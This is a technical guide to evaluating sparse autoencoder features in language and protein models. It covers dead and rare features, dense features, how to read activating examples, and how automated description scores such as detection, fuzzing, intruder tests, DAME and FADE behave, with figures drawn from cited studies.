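Training adjusts a feature's directions only on tokens where the feature fires, so it no longer changes a feature that has stopped firing. A sparsity penalty can cause a feature to stop firing, and so can TopK, if the feature's activation is never among the k largest. Gao and colleagues found that up to 90% of the features in a dictionary for GPT-2 small died when they did nothing to prevent it.

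Bricken and colleagues *resampled* dead features during training. At four points, they took every feature that had not fired for 12,500 steps and reset its direction to that of an input the autoencoder reconstructed badly. They gave each reset feature a short encoder vector so that it would fire only weakly at first and not disturb the other features.

Gao and colleagues instead added an auxiliary loss, AuxK. On each token, it selects the dead features with the largest values, typically 512, and uses them to reconstruct the error left by the main features. The squared difference between that error and its reconstruction is added to the main loss with a weight of about 1/32. Dead features are therefore updated towards what the dictionary is missing, which takes about 10% more computation. With AuxK and encoder directions initialised to match the decoder's, only 7% of the features in their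 16-million-feature GPT-4 dictionary were dead.

AuxK often works well elsewhere too. In *Explanations that Transfer* (2026), which applies autoencoders to medical search, it cut the share of dead features from 29.4% to 0.4% at 64 active features. Raising the number of active features to 256 without AuxK lowered the share to 4.1%. In *Size Doesn't Matter* (2026), 54% to 69% of features in standard dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B died without the auxiliary loss, but at most 0.1% died when the encoder scored inputs by cosine similarity, also without the loss. The method in *Aligned Training* (2026) prevents most deaths by constraining the directions during training. Around 20% of features were dead in its comparison dictionaries, which had about 4,000 features each.

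### When most features die anyway

AuxK fails on some models. In *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, Simon, Adams and Zou (2026) trained identically configured autoencoders on many models. Almost no features died on GPT-2, but 72% died on AlphaFold 3, which predicts protein structure. In the worst cases, at least 75% of features stayed dead even with AuxK.

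They traced the problem to the average activation vector, μ. Before the sparsity step, and with the offsets at zero as they are when training starts, a feature's value is

eᵢ · μ + eᵢ · (x − μ)

The first term is the same for every input, and only the second varies. Suppose one number in the activation vector is always about 1,000 while the others vary by about 1. A feature whose encoder weight on that number is +0.01 gets a constant +10 and fires on every input, while a feature with a weight of −0.01 gets −10 and never fires. Most features are therefore always on or always off before training begins.

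Simon and colleagues measure the severity of this effect by γ = ‖μ‖/‖σ‖, where σ lists the standard deviation of each number in the activation vector. For a TopK autoencoder, they derive the share of features that are dead at the start as approximately

Φ(t − C/γ)

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, C is about 4.26 for a test on 100,000 inputs, and t depends on the share of features that can be active at once. With 64 active features out of 8,192, t is about 2.42. For AlphaFold 3, γ is about 15 and the formula gives 98%, which matches the measured share. Across 454 combinations of model and layer, γ had a rank correlation of 0.89 with the share of features that never reached the top k.

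Some of these features recover during training. Features whose positive values are too small to make the top k start to fire as the values of the leading features shrink. Features whose values are always negative can recover only if the autoencoder's offset b moves close to μ, which takes a long time when μ is large. AuxK doesn't help these features because it also sets negative values to zero. In artificial data with γ of 30 or more, 75–90% of features were still dead after 2 million steps.

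Simon and colleagues' remedy is to set b to the centre of the activation vectors before training. In one layer of ESM3, a protein model, about 75% of features were dead after ordinary training and about 25% with AuxK, but almost none with centring. A centred dictionary with 2,048 features also had good matches for more known biological concepts (100 of 187) than an ordinary one with 8,192 features (73). For Evo 1, a DNA model in which four directions contain 99% of the variation, they also had to rescale the activation vectors so that they varied equally in every direction.

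Simon and colleagues trained a dictionary with no dead features for every language model they tested. If many features in a language-model dictionary are dead, the cause is therefore more likely to be its training settings, such as a learning rate or sparsity penalty that is too high. When 70% of a 32,000-feature dictionary is dead, at most 9,600 features are working, and these may mix concepts, as features in a narrow dictionary do.

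### Telling a dead feature from a rare one

A feature that never fires in a sample may just be rare. If it fires on a fraction p of all tokens, and the n sampled tokens are independent, the probability that it stays silent throughout the sample is

(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−pn)

The table gives this probability for three sample sizes. Simon and colleagues test for dead features on 100,000 inputs, the Neuronpedia page described earlier used about 3 million tokens, and Gao and colleagues count a feature as dead only if it doesn't fire for 10 million tokens.

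| The feature fires on | Silent in 100,000 tokens | Silent in 3 million | Silent in 10 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 token in 100,000 | 37% | almost 0% | almost 0% |
| 1 token in 1 million | 90% | 5% | 0.005% |
| 1 token in 10 million | 99% | 74% | 37% |

If a feature never fires in n tokens, we can rule out only frequencies above about 3/n with 95% confidence, because e^(−3) is about 5%. A feature that hasn't fired in 10 million tokens could still fire as often as once every 3.3 million tokens. Collecting 20 activating examples of a feature that fires on one token in 10 million would take about 200 million tokens.

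The problem is worse in real text because neighbouring tokens are not independent. A feature for a rare language might fire hundreds of times in one document and nowhere else, so the number of documents matters more than the number of tokens. Bricken and colleagues took only 10 tokens from each passage when they built their feature pages, which spreads the sample over more documents. The type of text also matters, since a feature for computer code will look dead in a sample of novels.

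What counts as rare also depends on the dictionary. The average firing frequency across features is L0 divided by the dictionary's width. Templeton and colleagues' dictionary has 34 million features and an L0 below 300, so its average feature fires on less than one token in 110,000. A cutoff of one in 10,000, which is reasonable for a small dictionary, would flag more than 90% of its features.

Some features that rarely fire are highly interpretable. *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders* (2025) found no correlation between firing frequency and interpretability. One feature, for a raised hemidiaphragm (one half of the muscle below the lungs), fired on only 159 of 500,000 samples, but its description predicted its firing with an F1 score of 0.97. A sample of 1,000 would have missed this feature 73% of the time.

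Other rare features have failed but are not completely dead. *SynthSAEBench* tested dictionaries on artificial data and found that, at low L0, many features counted as dead still fired occasionally. This was most common in Matryoshka dictionaries and happened even with an auxiliary loss, probably because training had settled on a poor solution.

### The ultra-low-frequency cluster

Early dictionaries had many of these half-dead features. When Bricken and colleagues plotted the firing frequencies of one dictionary on a logarithmic scale, they saw two peaks, at about one token in 100,000 and one in 10 million. They reported informally that almost all the features around the higher-frequency peak were interpretable and almost none around the lower-frequency one were. In some wide dictionaries the two groups overlapped in frequency, but the researchers could separate them by also plotting each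 feature's encoder offset cᵢ and the dot product of its encoder and decoder directions.

In *Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic's Dictionary Learning Paper* (2023), Nanda found that about 60% of the 16,384 features in his dictionary fired on fewer than one token in 10,000. Of these, 97.5% had an encoder direction with a cosine similarity above 0.95 to the group's average, so nearly all of them were detecting the same thing. On one input, 95% of the group fired at once. Their decoder directions, however, had little in common. With the whole group removed, the reconstruction still preserved 91% of the model's performance, down from 92%.

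When Nanda retrained the autoencoder from a different random start, nearly the same encoder direction appeared, with a similarity of 0.96. He took this as a sign that the direction reflected something true about the model, though he couldn't work out what. He then forced a new autoencoder to avoid that direction, and its rare features clustered around a different one.

A commenter on Nanda's post suggested that the features were still dying. Training updates a useless feature only when it fires, and those updates make it fire less often, so it dies more and more slowly. Many such features could end up with the same encoder direction if that direction best kept them from firing.

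Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) gives a similar account and identifies the direction. Some of the model's neurons are only weakly active on all text. The autoencoder subtracts its offset b before encoding, which leaves a nearly constant value for each of these neurons. A feature that gives them weights of the opposite sign gets a constant negative contribution and fires less. The sparsity penalty pushes every failing feature in this same direction. Because the neurons are part of the model, the direction can recur when the autoencoder is retrained, even though the features represent nothing useful.

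This explanation fits the evidence well, including the new cluster that formed when Nanda blocked the old direction. It also means that a feature doesn't necessarily represent a concept just because its direction recurs across training runs. To look for a similar cluster in another dictionary, a researcher can average the encoder directions of the rarest features and compare each direction with that average, since independent rare concepts shouldn't nearly all point the same way.

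### Dense features as training artefacts

Dense features, usually defined as those that fire on more than 10% of tokens, are at the other extreme. Early evidence suggested they were a side effect of the loss. Anthropic tried a sparsity penalty that stops growing once a feature is strongly active. It improved reconstruction at a given L0 but also produced many more high-frequency features, and the dictionaries became much harder to interpret.

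In a 2025 research update, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind explained why a penalty on L0 permits dense features. L0 is the sum of the features' firing frequencies, so it is the same whether two features each fire on 25% of tokens or one fires on 50% and the other never fires. Training will keep a dense feature if it improves reconstruction enough. The same is true of TopK, which fixes only the number of active features.

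They changed the penalty for JumpReLU autoencoders, in which each feature has its own learned threshold for firing. If pᵢ is the firing frequency of feature i, the new penalty is proportional to the sum over all features of

pᵢ + pᵢ²/p₀

The constant p₀ sets the frequency at which the squared term starts to dominate. With p₀ = 0.1, the penalty increases by only 1% for a feature that fires on 0.1% of tokens, but becomes six times as large for one that fires on 50%.

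On Gemma 2 9B, the new penalty removed most high-frequency features and left the rest of the frequency distribution almost unchanged. Reconstruction was slightly worse than with the ordinary JumpReLU penalty but still compared well with TopK. To measure interpretability, Smith and colleagues weighted each feature's score by its firing frequency. In an unweighted average, a few unreadable dense features would barely affect the result among thousands of readable rare ones, even if the dense features accounted for most of the reconstruction. Dictionaries trained with the new penalty tended to score higher on the weighted measure than ordinary JumpReLU ones. At every level of sparsity, interpretability fell as firing frequency rose.

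Smith and colleagues were not sure the change was an improvement. The penalty may split one dense feature into several less frequent ones that are just as hard to interpret, and some dense features may be meaningful in ways nobody has worked out.

*Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), a study of a protein-structure model, also links high firing frequency to poor interpretability. It found almost no clearly interpretable features in a high-frequency band. The study had first compared stable and unstable features within that band, and saw no difference in interpretability because nearly all of them scored badly. Comparisons between groups of features should therefore account for firing frequency and cover more than one frequency range.

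### Dense features as part of the model

*Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo et al., 2025) argues that dense features reflect something real in the model. Rajamanoharan, who helped design the frequency penalty, co-wrote the paper.

In their main test, on layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B, they removed all the directions spanned by a dictionary's dense features from the activation vectors and trained a new autoencoder on what was left. It learned almost no dense features. When they instead removed the directions of an equal number of ordinary features, dense features appeared as before. The results were the same with dictionaries of 16,384 and 32,768 features. Longer training didn't reduce the number of dense features.

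The test is good evidence that the activation vectors contain a region that produces dense features, but not that each dense feature corresponds to a single concept. Sun and colleagues point out that dense features fire together so often that training could learn mixtures of the model's true directions and reconstruct the activations just as well.

They also found that dense features tend to come in opposite, or *antipodal*, pairs. A feature can only add a positive amount of its decoder direction, so the autoencoder needs two features to represent a quantity that can be positive or negative. If one of the two fires on nearly every token, each could easily have a frequency near 50%. For each feature, Sun and colleagues compute

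sᵢ = max over j of cos(eᵢ, eⱼ) · cos(dᵢ, dⱼ)

where j runs over all the other features. Similarities of −0.96 and −0.97 give a score of 0.93. Two identical features would also score highly, but the researchers found no such duplicates. Most features that fired on more than 30% of tokens scored above 0.9. It makes sense to study such a pair as one quantity, since half of it may be unreadable alone.

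Sun and colleagues then sorted dense features into six types, with a test that a program can run for each.

| Type | What it tracks | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Distance from the start of a sentence, a paragraph or the whole text | Rank correlation with that distance above 0.4 or below −0.4 |
| Context-binding | The topic under discussion, which differs from text to text | More than 75% of the changes from steering go the expected way |
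| Nullspace | Directions with little direct effect on the next token | A score above 0.2 for the encoder's overlap with the 10 least influential output directions |
| Alphabet | The first letter of the next token | At least 90% of the 100 most promoted or most suppressed tokens share a first letter |
| Meaningful-word | Nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs | These word classes predict firing with an AUC above 0.75, where 0.5 is chance |
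| PCA | The direction in which activation vectors vary most | Cosine similarity above 0.75 with that direction |

Several of these types would look noisy on an ordinary feature page. Sun and colleagues asked a language model to describe one context-binding feature from five examples at a time. Its descriptions were specific when the examples came from a single text (for example, mentions of the band Greta Van Fleet) and vague when they came from different texts. They then steered the model with pairs of these features and had a language model judge which feature's examples the output resembled. For the strongest pairs, the judge was unsure in 2–5% of cases when the examples came from the same text, and in 53–80% when they came from other texts. The feature may therefore mark whichever topic is current, though the researchers can't rule out that it marks a general property that is hard to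 describe.

Nullspace features are also hard to interpret from examples, but some have a measurable effect. Removing the direction of one pair of these features from layer 25 made the model more certain of its next token. Freezing the model's last rescaling step reduced this effect, which suggests the model uses the direction to control its confidence. Nullspace features made up 40% of the dense features in that layer, and alphabet features another 20%.

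However, Sun and colleagues explained less than half of the dense features across the whole model. They suspect that some of the rest are noisy mixtures of rarer features, but have no way to tell which. The cutoffs in the table are rough, and the types come mainly from one model with one dictionary per layer.

Simon and colleagues' work points to another kind of dense feature, which appears where μ is large. These features fire on everything because their encoder directions line up with μ, and they may do little except reconstruct the average. Sun and colleagues found a group of dense features in Gemma whose decoder directions lined up with the autoencoder's offset, b. A high cosine similarity between a dense feature's decoder direction and μ or b is therefore a reason to suspect that the feature carries a constant.

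The two papers on dense features conflict less than their titles suggest. Smith and colleagues showed that dense features are hard to read and that a dictionary without them performs only slightly worse. Sun and colleagues showed that dense features come from the model's activations and that some have identifiable roles. Neither result justifies deleting a feature just because it is dense.

### What to remove and what to inspect first

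Only a few results justify removing a feature immediately. A feature can be removed if its encoder or decoder direction has shrunk to zero, because it then either doesn't respond to the input or adds nothing to the reconstruction. It can also be removed if it never fires on a large sample of the kind of text under study, since removing it doesn't change any reconstruction in that sample, though it may be worth restoring for other text. Rare features can be removed as a group if nearly all of them share one encoder direction and turning them off together adds almost no error.

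The other statistics only help decide what to read first. Features that add a lot of error when silenced should be read early, because misreading them would distort the analysis most. If silencing a rare feature adds a large error on the few tokens where it fires, it needs a bigger sample before anyone judges its examples. Features with nearly identical decoder directions are best read side by side. A dense feature should be checked for an opposite partner and put through Sun and colleagues' tests before anyone reads its activating examples, which may look meaningless even when the feature has a clear role. Low encoder–decoder similarity, a small typical activation and a low average error can move a feature down the list, but none of them alone shows that it is bad.

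## Checking whether the activating examples share a pattern

After screening has ranked the features, a researcher starts with the first one and looks for a pattern in the passages on which it fires most strongly. There usually is one, but it is weaker evidence of a good feature than it seems, because the strongest examples of almost any direction resemble one another.

*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) found that the sentences that most activate a single neuron in BERT, an early Google language model, can share different patterns in different datasets. Neuron 221's top sentences among questions from the website Quora asked about the meaning of songs. Its top sentences from Wikipedia began with dates, and those from novels described characters taking things out of a coat, pocket or briefcase. A researcher with only one of these datasets would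 have reached a confident but wrong answer. The neurons in the study averaged 2.5 distinct patterns across four datasets.

Two annotators then looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences, without knowing whether each set was a top ten or a random draw. Both found a pattern in 80% of the top tens for neurons and 82% of those for random directions, but in only 14% of the randomly drawn sets. The neurons therefore looked no more meaningful than random directions. Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute this partly to BERT placing similar sentences close together and each dataset in its own region. The sentences furthest along any direction thus tend to be neighbours and look alike, even if the direction means nothing.

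Sparse autoencoder features are inactive on most text, unlike BERT's neurons, but the geometry that can make a BERT neuron's top examples look coherent can do the same for a feature's. The top examples can also leave out a second theme that activates the feature less strongly.

### A reading procedure

A better sample covers the whole range of activation strength. The researcher sorts the feature's firings by strength, divides them into ten equal groups (deciles), and reads a few passages from each, drawn from different documents and kinds of text. If a second theme accounts for 10% of the firings, a random sample of 20 will miss it 12% of the time, and a sample of 40 will miss it 1.5% of the time. It is normal for some of the weakest examples to fit the pattern less clearly, as with the Arabic-script feature.

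The researcher should write down a hypothesis before reading the description on the page. People see patterns easily. In 38% of Bolukbasi and colleagues' random sets, one annotator found a pattern and the other didn't. Reading a description first makes it even easier to find what it mentions. The hypothesis should be specific enough that an example could contradict it, and it helps to form it on half of the examples and check it on the other half.

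The next step is to look for near misses, passages that resemble the activating examples but don't activate the feature. One way to find them is to change a single word in an activating passage and run it again. Another is to search a large sample for the word or topic in the hypothesis and read the passages on which the feature didn't fire. A near miss can show that the hypothesis is too broad. It can also reveal absorption, as "short" did for the "starts with S" feature. A separate sensitivity test measures how often a feature misses such cases.

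Finally, the researcher reads the examples of the features with the most similar decoder directions. Zhang and Wang describe a feature from a small dictionary for the model Pythia-160M that fires on "he" and "she" but not on "they", so "third-person pronouns" would be a reasonable label but too broad. Another feature, whose decoder direction has a cosine similarity of 0.76 with the first, fires on "they", and the two never fired on the same token in a fresh sample. Reading both sets of examples side by side shows that each feature covers only some of the pronouns.

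### Scoring a description

Nobody can read millions of features this way, so researchers use one language model to write descriptions and another to judge them. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) gave Llama 3.1 70B a set of 40 activating passages for each feature, with the activating tokens marked. They put the cost at about $200 per million descriptions. When the passages came only from the top of the activation range, the descriptions were concise and specific but fitted weaker examples badly, a problem that a test using only strong examples would miss. Passages from all deciles of activation gave descriptions with wider coverage, though some were too vague to be useful.

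One of their features fires on words such as "retreat" and "regression", and its description mentions movement or change, often a return or reversal. The main scoring methods would test that description in different ways.

In *simulation*, the judge reads the description and predicts how strongly the feature fires on each token of a passage. For "were forced to retreat", it should predict a high value for "retreat" and zero for the other words. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual values. Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI introduced this method for neurons in 2023. It takes a lot of compute, so researchers usually run it on only a few passages, often chosen because the feature fires strongly on them.

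In *detection*, the judge reads whole passages and decides whether the feature fires anywhere in each. It should answer yes for "were forced to retreat" and no for a list of frozen foods. Paulo and colleagues used 100 activating passages, ten from each decile, and 100 non-activating ones. A common detection score is *balanced accuracy*, the average of the judge's accuracies on activating and non-activating passages, for which guessing gives 0.5.

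In *fuzzing*, some tokens in each passage are marked, and the judge decides whether those tokens activate the feature. If the feature activates on "retreat" but not on "forced", only a mark on "retreat" would be correct. A description that identifies the word but not the context can do well on fuzzing and badly on detection, so both tests are worth running.

Paulo and colleagues estimated the cost of scoring 100,000 features with Llama 70B at $588 for detection, $676 for fuzzing, and between $3,600 and $18,700 for simulation. They also asked people to rate 81 descriptions. Fuzzing scores had a rank correlation of 0.69 with the ratings, compared with 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection.

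Two other methods agreed less well with human ratings. *Embedding* scoring turns the description and the passages into vectors and checks whether the activating passages are closer to the description than the other passages are. It costs only about $50 per 100,000 features, but its correlation with the ratings was 0.32. *Surprisal* scoring checks whether the description helps a language model predict the activating passages, and its correlation was 0.34. Both are suitable for rough sorting at most. A low score on any of these methods may result from a poor description rather than a bad feature.

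### Base rates

A high detection score can hide a large number of false matches. Suppose that a feature fires on 100 of 100,000 passages, and that its description fits 80 of those and 400 of the silent ones. Then:

- accuracy on activating passages = 80 / 100 = 0.80
- accuracy on silent passages = 99,500 / 99,900 = 0.996
- balanced accuracy = (0.80 + 0.996) / 2 ≈ 0.90
- share of matching passages that activate the feature = 80 / 480 ≈ 0.17

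Only one in six passages that match the description activates the feature, even though the description has high balanced accuracy. Passages that don't activate the feature outnumber those that do by about a thousand to one, so wrongly matching even 0.4% of them produces five times as many false matches as true ones.

An ordinary detection test would probably not reveal this, because 100 silent passages drawn at random would contain no false matches about two-thirds of the time. The remedy is to search a large sample for text that fits the description and count how often the feature fires on it. Near misses also help, because they are the silent passages that a description is most likely to fit.

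Drawing every test passage at random causes the opposite problem. In this example, about 90% of random samples of 100 passages would contain no activating passage. As Zhang and Wang point out, a judge that always answers that the feature doesn't fire would make any description of a rare feature look perfect on such a sample.

### How much a score depends on the sample

Scores also vary with choices unrelated to the feature. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) scored the same features repeatedly while changing one part of the procedure at a time. It measured reliability with the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between features. A value of 1 means every feature keeps its score, and values near zero or below mean the scores don't distinguish between features. In the table, the first number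 in each cell is for Pythia-160M and the second is for Apertus-8B, a larger language model.

| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random draw of activating examples | −0.02, −0.05 | 0.18, 0.07 | 0.35, 0.16 |
| Collection of text | 0.03, 0.16 | 0.15, 0.41 | 0.08, 0.02 |
| Model that writes the description | 0.57, 0.44 | 0.75, 0.85 | 0.30, 0.13 |
| Wording of the description | 0.86, 0.93 | 0.82, 0.93 | 0.24, 0.27 |

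Detection was the most stable method overall, but its scores for individual features still changed almost completely with a new draw of examples. The ten best-scoring features on one draw overlapped with the ten best on another about as much as expected by chance. Average scores hardly moved, so a researcher who looked only at averages wouldn't notice the change. Some of the variation between text collections may reflect real differences, since a feature can be clear in prose but unclear in code.

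Fuzzing scores changed even when the description was only reworded, although they had agreed well with human ratings in the earlier study. These results are compatible, because a score can match people's judgements on one fixed set of passages and still change on the next set.

Scores would probably be steadier with more text. Van der Ben and colleagues sampled 10,000 passages of 32 tokens from each collection, or about 320,000 tokens, which contain few examples of a rare feature. They recommend scoring features on several independent samples of text before relying on the results. The intraclass correlation should be at least 0.5, and the top features from different samples should overlap at least twice as much as chance predicts. For a single feature, how much its scores vary between samples shows how seriously to take a difference of a few points.

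### Intruder tests

An intruder test checks whether the examples belong together, without using a description. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, showed a judge four passages that activate a feature and one that doesn't, and asked for the odd one out. All four activating passages came from the same decile of activation strength. A judge guessing at random would be right 20% of the time.

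The researchers took the test on 56 features from a small language model and averaged 65%, or 78% on the strongest examples. They scored above 80% on a third of the features and below 30% on one in seven. Claude Sonnet 3.5's scores had a rank correlation of 0.85 with theirs and tended to be slightly lower. Llama 3.1 8B averaged only 27%, so the choice of judge matters.

Paulo and Belrose also tried a version in which all five passages activate the feature but one comes from a different decile. If a feature only marked the presence of one concept, strong and weak examples would look alike and the judge would pick the odd one out about 20% of the time. With four of the strongest examples and one of the weakest, Llama 3.1 70B picked correctly 51% of the time. Many features therefore respond to somewhat different text at different strengths, which is another reason to read examples from every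 decile.

### Setting a pass mark

*Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (August 2026) shows how much the verdict depends on the pass mark. In each trial, the judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, saw four protein stretches that activate a feature and one intruder, each 33 amino acids long. Most features had about 42 trials. Of the 141 features tested, 61 beat chance at the 5% significance level, but only 17 reached the study's pass mark of 0.5.

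The two standards answer different questions. With 42 trials, a feature beats chance if the judge gets 14 right, or 33%. If the judge either recognises the pattern or guesses, it recognises the pattern in a share of trials equal to

(accuracy − 0.20) / 0.80

This is about 17% of trials when accuracy is 33% and 37.5% when it is 50%. The weaker test therefore shows only that some pattern exists. At most about seven of the 141 features would pass by luck, so most of the 61 probably have a pattern. A pass mark of 0.5 is better for deciding which features are worth describing, and a researcher who needs a feature to be clear throughout its range should set it higher.

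A pass mark is useful only if the judge and the trials work properly. In the Boltz-1 study, the judge at first scored 0.17, no better than guessing, on 20 control cases with a known amino-acid pattern. The score was low because the judge's answers were limited to 16 tokens, and raising the limit to 512 brought it to 0.97. Running a few features with known answers first would catch a fault like this.

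The marks showing where the feature fires can also reveal which stretch of amino acids is the intruder. Genuine stretches are centred on the feature's peak, so if the intruder's marks are placed at random, a program given only the positions of the marks can find the intruder 80% of the time. The study avoided this by giving the intruder a pattern of marks copied from another genuine stretch, which reduced the program's accuracy to 20%. Paulo and Belrose highlighted random tokens in their intruders, so their scores may be partly inflated by the same effect.

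Even with the marks corrected, the judge relied heavily on which amino acids were marked. A simple rule comparing only these was right in 36% of trials, slightly more than the judge's 34%, and passed 16 of the same 17 features. The test therefore gives little evidence that the judge recognised anything about the surrounding protein. The study recommends near misses, which are intruders with the same marked amino acid as the genuine examples. For text, the equivalent is an intruder with the same marked word in a different context.

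A feature that fails the test may still be meaningful. One feature scored 0.42, below the pass mark, but fired disproportionately at known zinc-binding sites. Descriptions of features that pass may also be wrong. A separate run of the judge model described the 17 features that passed. Database annotations supported what it wrote about the amino acid in every case, but supported what it wrote about the context in only 11 of the 16 cases the researchers could check.

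### Features that carry most of the activity

To score separately the few features that supply much of a dictionary's activity, Zhang and Wang measure a feature's *dominance* on a token as its share of the total activation:

fᵢ / (f₁ + f₂ + … + fₘ)

If three features fire on a token with values of 6, 3 and 1, their dominances are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. A feature's mean dominance is the average of these values over tokens. The formula ignores the lengths of the decoder directions, so it measures contribution fairly only if those lengths are similar.

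Their test, Dominance-Aware Monosemanticity Evaluation (DAME), divides the features of a dictionary into four groups by mean dominance and samples 20 from each. Mistral-7B, a small language model, writes a description of each feature from its 20 strongest passages, without seeing the activation values. It then answers 20 questions about other passages. In each question, it uses only the description to rank three passages by how strongly they activate the feature. One has strong activation, one moderate, and one weak or none. An answer counts only if the full order is correct, so random guessing would get about 17% right.

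Every question has one passage of each kind, so rare and common features are tested in the same way. This makes their scores easier to compare, but the scores don't measure how often text that fits the description activates the feature. DAME also excludes many rare features, because a feature must fire in at least 80 passages, which is 5% of the about 1,600 passages in the typical setup.

Zhang and Wang ran DAME on more than 600 dictionaries. The most dominant quarter of features averaged 61.8%, and the rest averaged 64.1%. The difference of 2.3 percentage points is less than half a question out of 20. Dominant features did worse in 65% of dictionaries, so in about a third they did at least as well as the others. The gap also varied with the type of autoencoder and the model:

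| Dictionaries | Dominant features minus the rest (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| BatchTopK | −5.9 |
| TopK | −5.1 |
| Matryoshka | −4.0 |
| Standard ReLU | −1.1 |
| JumpReLU | +1.1 (not significant) |
| Gated | +1.7 (not significant) |
| Pythia-160M, all types | −6.3 |
| OPT-125M, all types | +0.6 |
| GPT-2 small, those Zhang and Wang trained | +2.7 |

The pattern was inconsistent in larger models. Dominant features did worse in 75% of the dictionaries for Gemma 2 9B, but in only 42–50% of those for three Qwen3 models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, no more than expected by chance.

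Zhang and Wang suggest that the gap disappeared in Gated and JumpReLU dictionaries because so many features were active that none was very dominant. Tests on artificial data with controlled sparsity support this explanation for JumpReLU but not for Gated. All 15 JumpReLU dictionaries showed a significant gap on a related measure, but only three of the 15 Gated dictionaries did.

The gap remained when Zhang and Wang compared features with similar firing frequencies, so it didn't come from dominant features firing more often. Its size depended strongly on which language models served as describer and judge. On six dictionaries, different pairings gave average gaps between 3 and 19 points, always in the same direction.

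The meaning of the gap is less clear. Two dictionaries had gaps of about 10 and 12 points on DAME, but a yes-or-no test of the same features found no gap. So descriptions of dominant features may be as good as other descriptions at predicting where a feature fires, but worse at predicting how strongly it fires. Strength may not be the whole explanation, because on artificial data with known concepts, dominant features were also slightly less likely to fire within a single concept. Either way, the average gap is too small to count against any individual feature.

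### Features that write the same direction in different contexts

Dominant features were also more likely to have near-duplicates. Zhang and Wang counted two features as redundant if their decoder directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. In the median dictionary, the most dominant quarter of features had 1.64 times its proportional share of connections between redundant features. Some redundant features fire on the same text, while others fire on the same concept in different contexts, a pattern Zhang and Wang call *feature sharding*.

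Zhang and Wang's main example comes from a dictionary of 65,536 features for Pythia-160M. One feature fires on "the", and another fires on possessives such as "whose". The features' decoder directions have a similarity of 0.74, but their encoder directions have a similarity of only 0.21. In a sample of text, the first fired 316 times and the second 57 times, with only seven tokens in common. To test whether the features have the same effect, Zhang and Wang added each decoder direction to the model's activations at positions where neither feature was active. In 18 prompts such as "The organization has one clear", both directions made "aim" more likely, by similar amounts. Zhang and Wang chose this word after an exploratory search, so the result shows a shared effect on one word rather than on the model's output in general.

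Unlike absorption, sharding may leave no general feature, only several that each cover one context. A reader who sees only one of them can correctly describe when it fires without realising that other features cover the same concept in other contexts.

It isn't clear how common sharding is. Among feature pairs with similar decoder directions, 21.5% fired on largely separate tokens. But so did 80% of comparison pairs with dissimilar directions, so separate firing alone isn't evidence of sharding. Zhang and Wang therefore used a language model to check the examples of the candidate pairs. It consistently classified 15.8% of these pairs as two subclasses of one category, versus 3.3% of the comparison pairs. About half of the candidates had too few clear examples to decide.

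## Telling a bad feature from a bad description

A low detection or fuzzing score can have at least three causes. The feature may not respond to anything coherent, the language model that wrote the description (the describer) may have missed a real pattern, or the judge may have misapplied a good description. Each cause needs a different remedy, and the score alone isn't enough to identify the cause.

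One feature studied by Paulo and colleagues fires on text about food. When given examples from the feature's whole activation range, the describer produced a description about prepositions and articles, with a detection score of 0.54, barely better than guessing. When given only the strongest-activating examples, it produced a description about food and leftovers, which scored 0.89.

Another of their features fires on words such as "plus", and its description mentions conjunctions and logical operators. The description had a simulation score of 0.73 but an embedding score of only 0.43. The low score came from a flaw in the embedding method, since a sentence that contains "plus" doesn't resemble a sentence about conjunctions.

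Weak judges also lower scores. In *FADE*, Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025) asked several models to rate how clearly passages expressed a description, and compared their ratings with GPT-4o's. GPT-4o mini gave the same rating 89% of the time, versus 83% for Llama 3.1 8B and 72% for Llama 3.2 3B. On passages that GPT-4o rated as partly expressing the description, none of the models matched it even half the time.

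### Four measures of fit

FADE, the method that Puri and colleagues introduced, gives each pair of feature and description four scores between 0 and 1.

*Clarity* measures whether the description is precise enough to produce text that activates the feature. A language model writes new passages from the description, and P is the probability that one of them activates the feature more strongly than an ordinary passage does. Clarity is |2P − 1|, so it is 0 if P is 0.5 and 0.8 if P is 0.9.

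*Responsiveness* uses natural text. The judge rates whether each of 500 passages expresses the concept clearly, partly or not at all. Of these passages, 50 come from the top of the feature's activation range and 450 from lower down. The same formula then compares the passages that clearly express the concept with those that don't express it, leaving out the partial cases.

*Purity* uses the same ratings but penalises unrelated passages near the top. Passages are ranked from strongest to weakest activation. Each passage that expresses the concept gets a score, which is the share of passages up to and including it that express the concept, and purity is the average of these scores. Suppose 20 of the 500 passages express the concept, but 20 unrelated passages activate the feature more strongly than any of them. Each of the 20 concept passages still outranks 460 of the 480 others, so responsiveness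 is 0.92, but purity is 0.32.

*Faithfulness* measures whether the feature can make the model write about the concept. Puri and colleagues had the model continue 50 passages with the feature set to different strengths, and the judge rated the continuations. The score is

max(R_max − R₀, 0) / (1 − R₀)

where R₀ is the share of continuations that express the concept with the feature silenced, and R_max is the largest share at any strength. A rise from 10% to 55% gives a faithfulness of 0.5. The measure misses features that suppress a concept, and Puri and colleagues calculated it only when clarity and responsiveness were both at least 0.5.

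The first three scores are more useful together than separately:

| Pattern | Likely explanation | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Low clarity, high responsiveness and purity | The description is close but too loose | "Belt", for a feature that fires on "under someone's belt" |
| Low clarity and purity | The feature also fires on a lot of unrelated text | A feature that fires on "each" and on many other common words |
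| Low purity only | The description covers one of several concepts | A polysemantic feature described by its main concept |
| Low responsiveness and purity | The description is much too broad, or wrong | A description that fits many passages on which the feature is silent |

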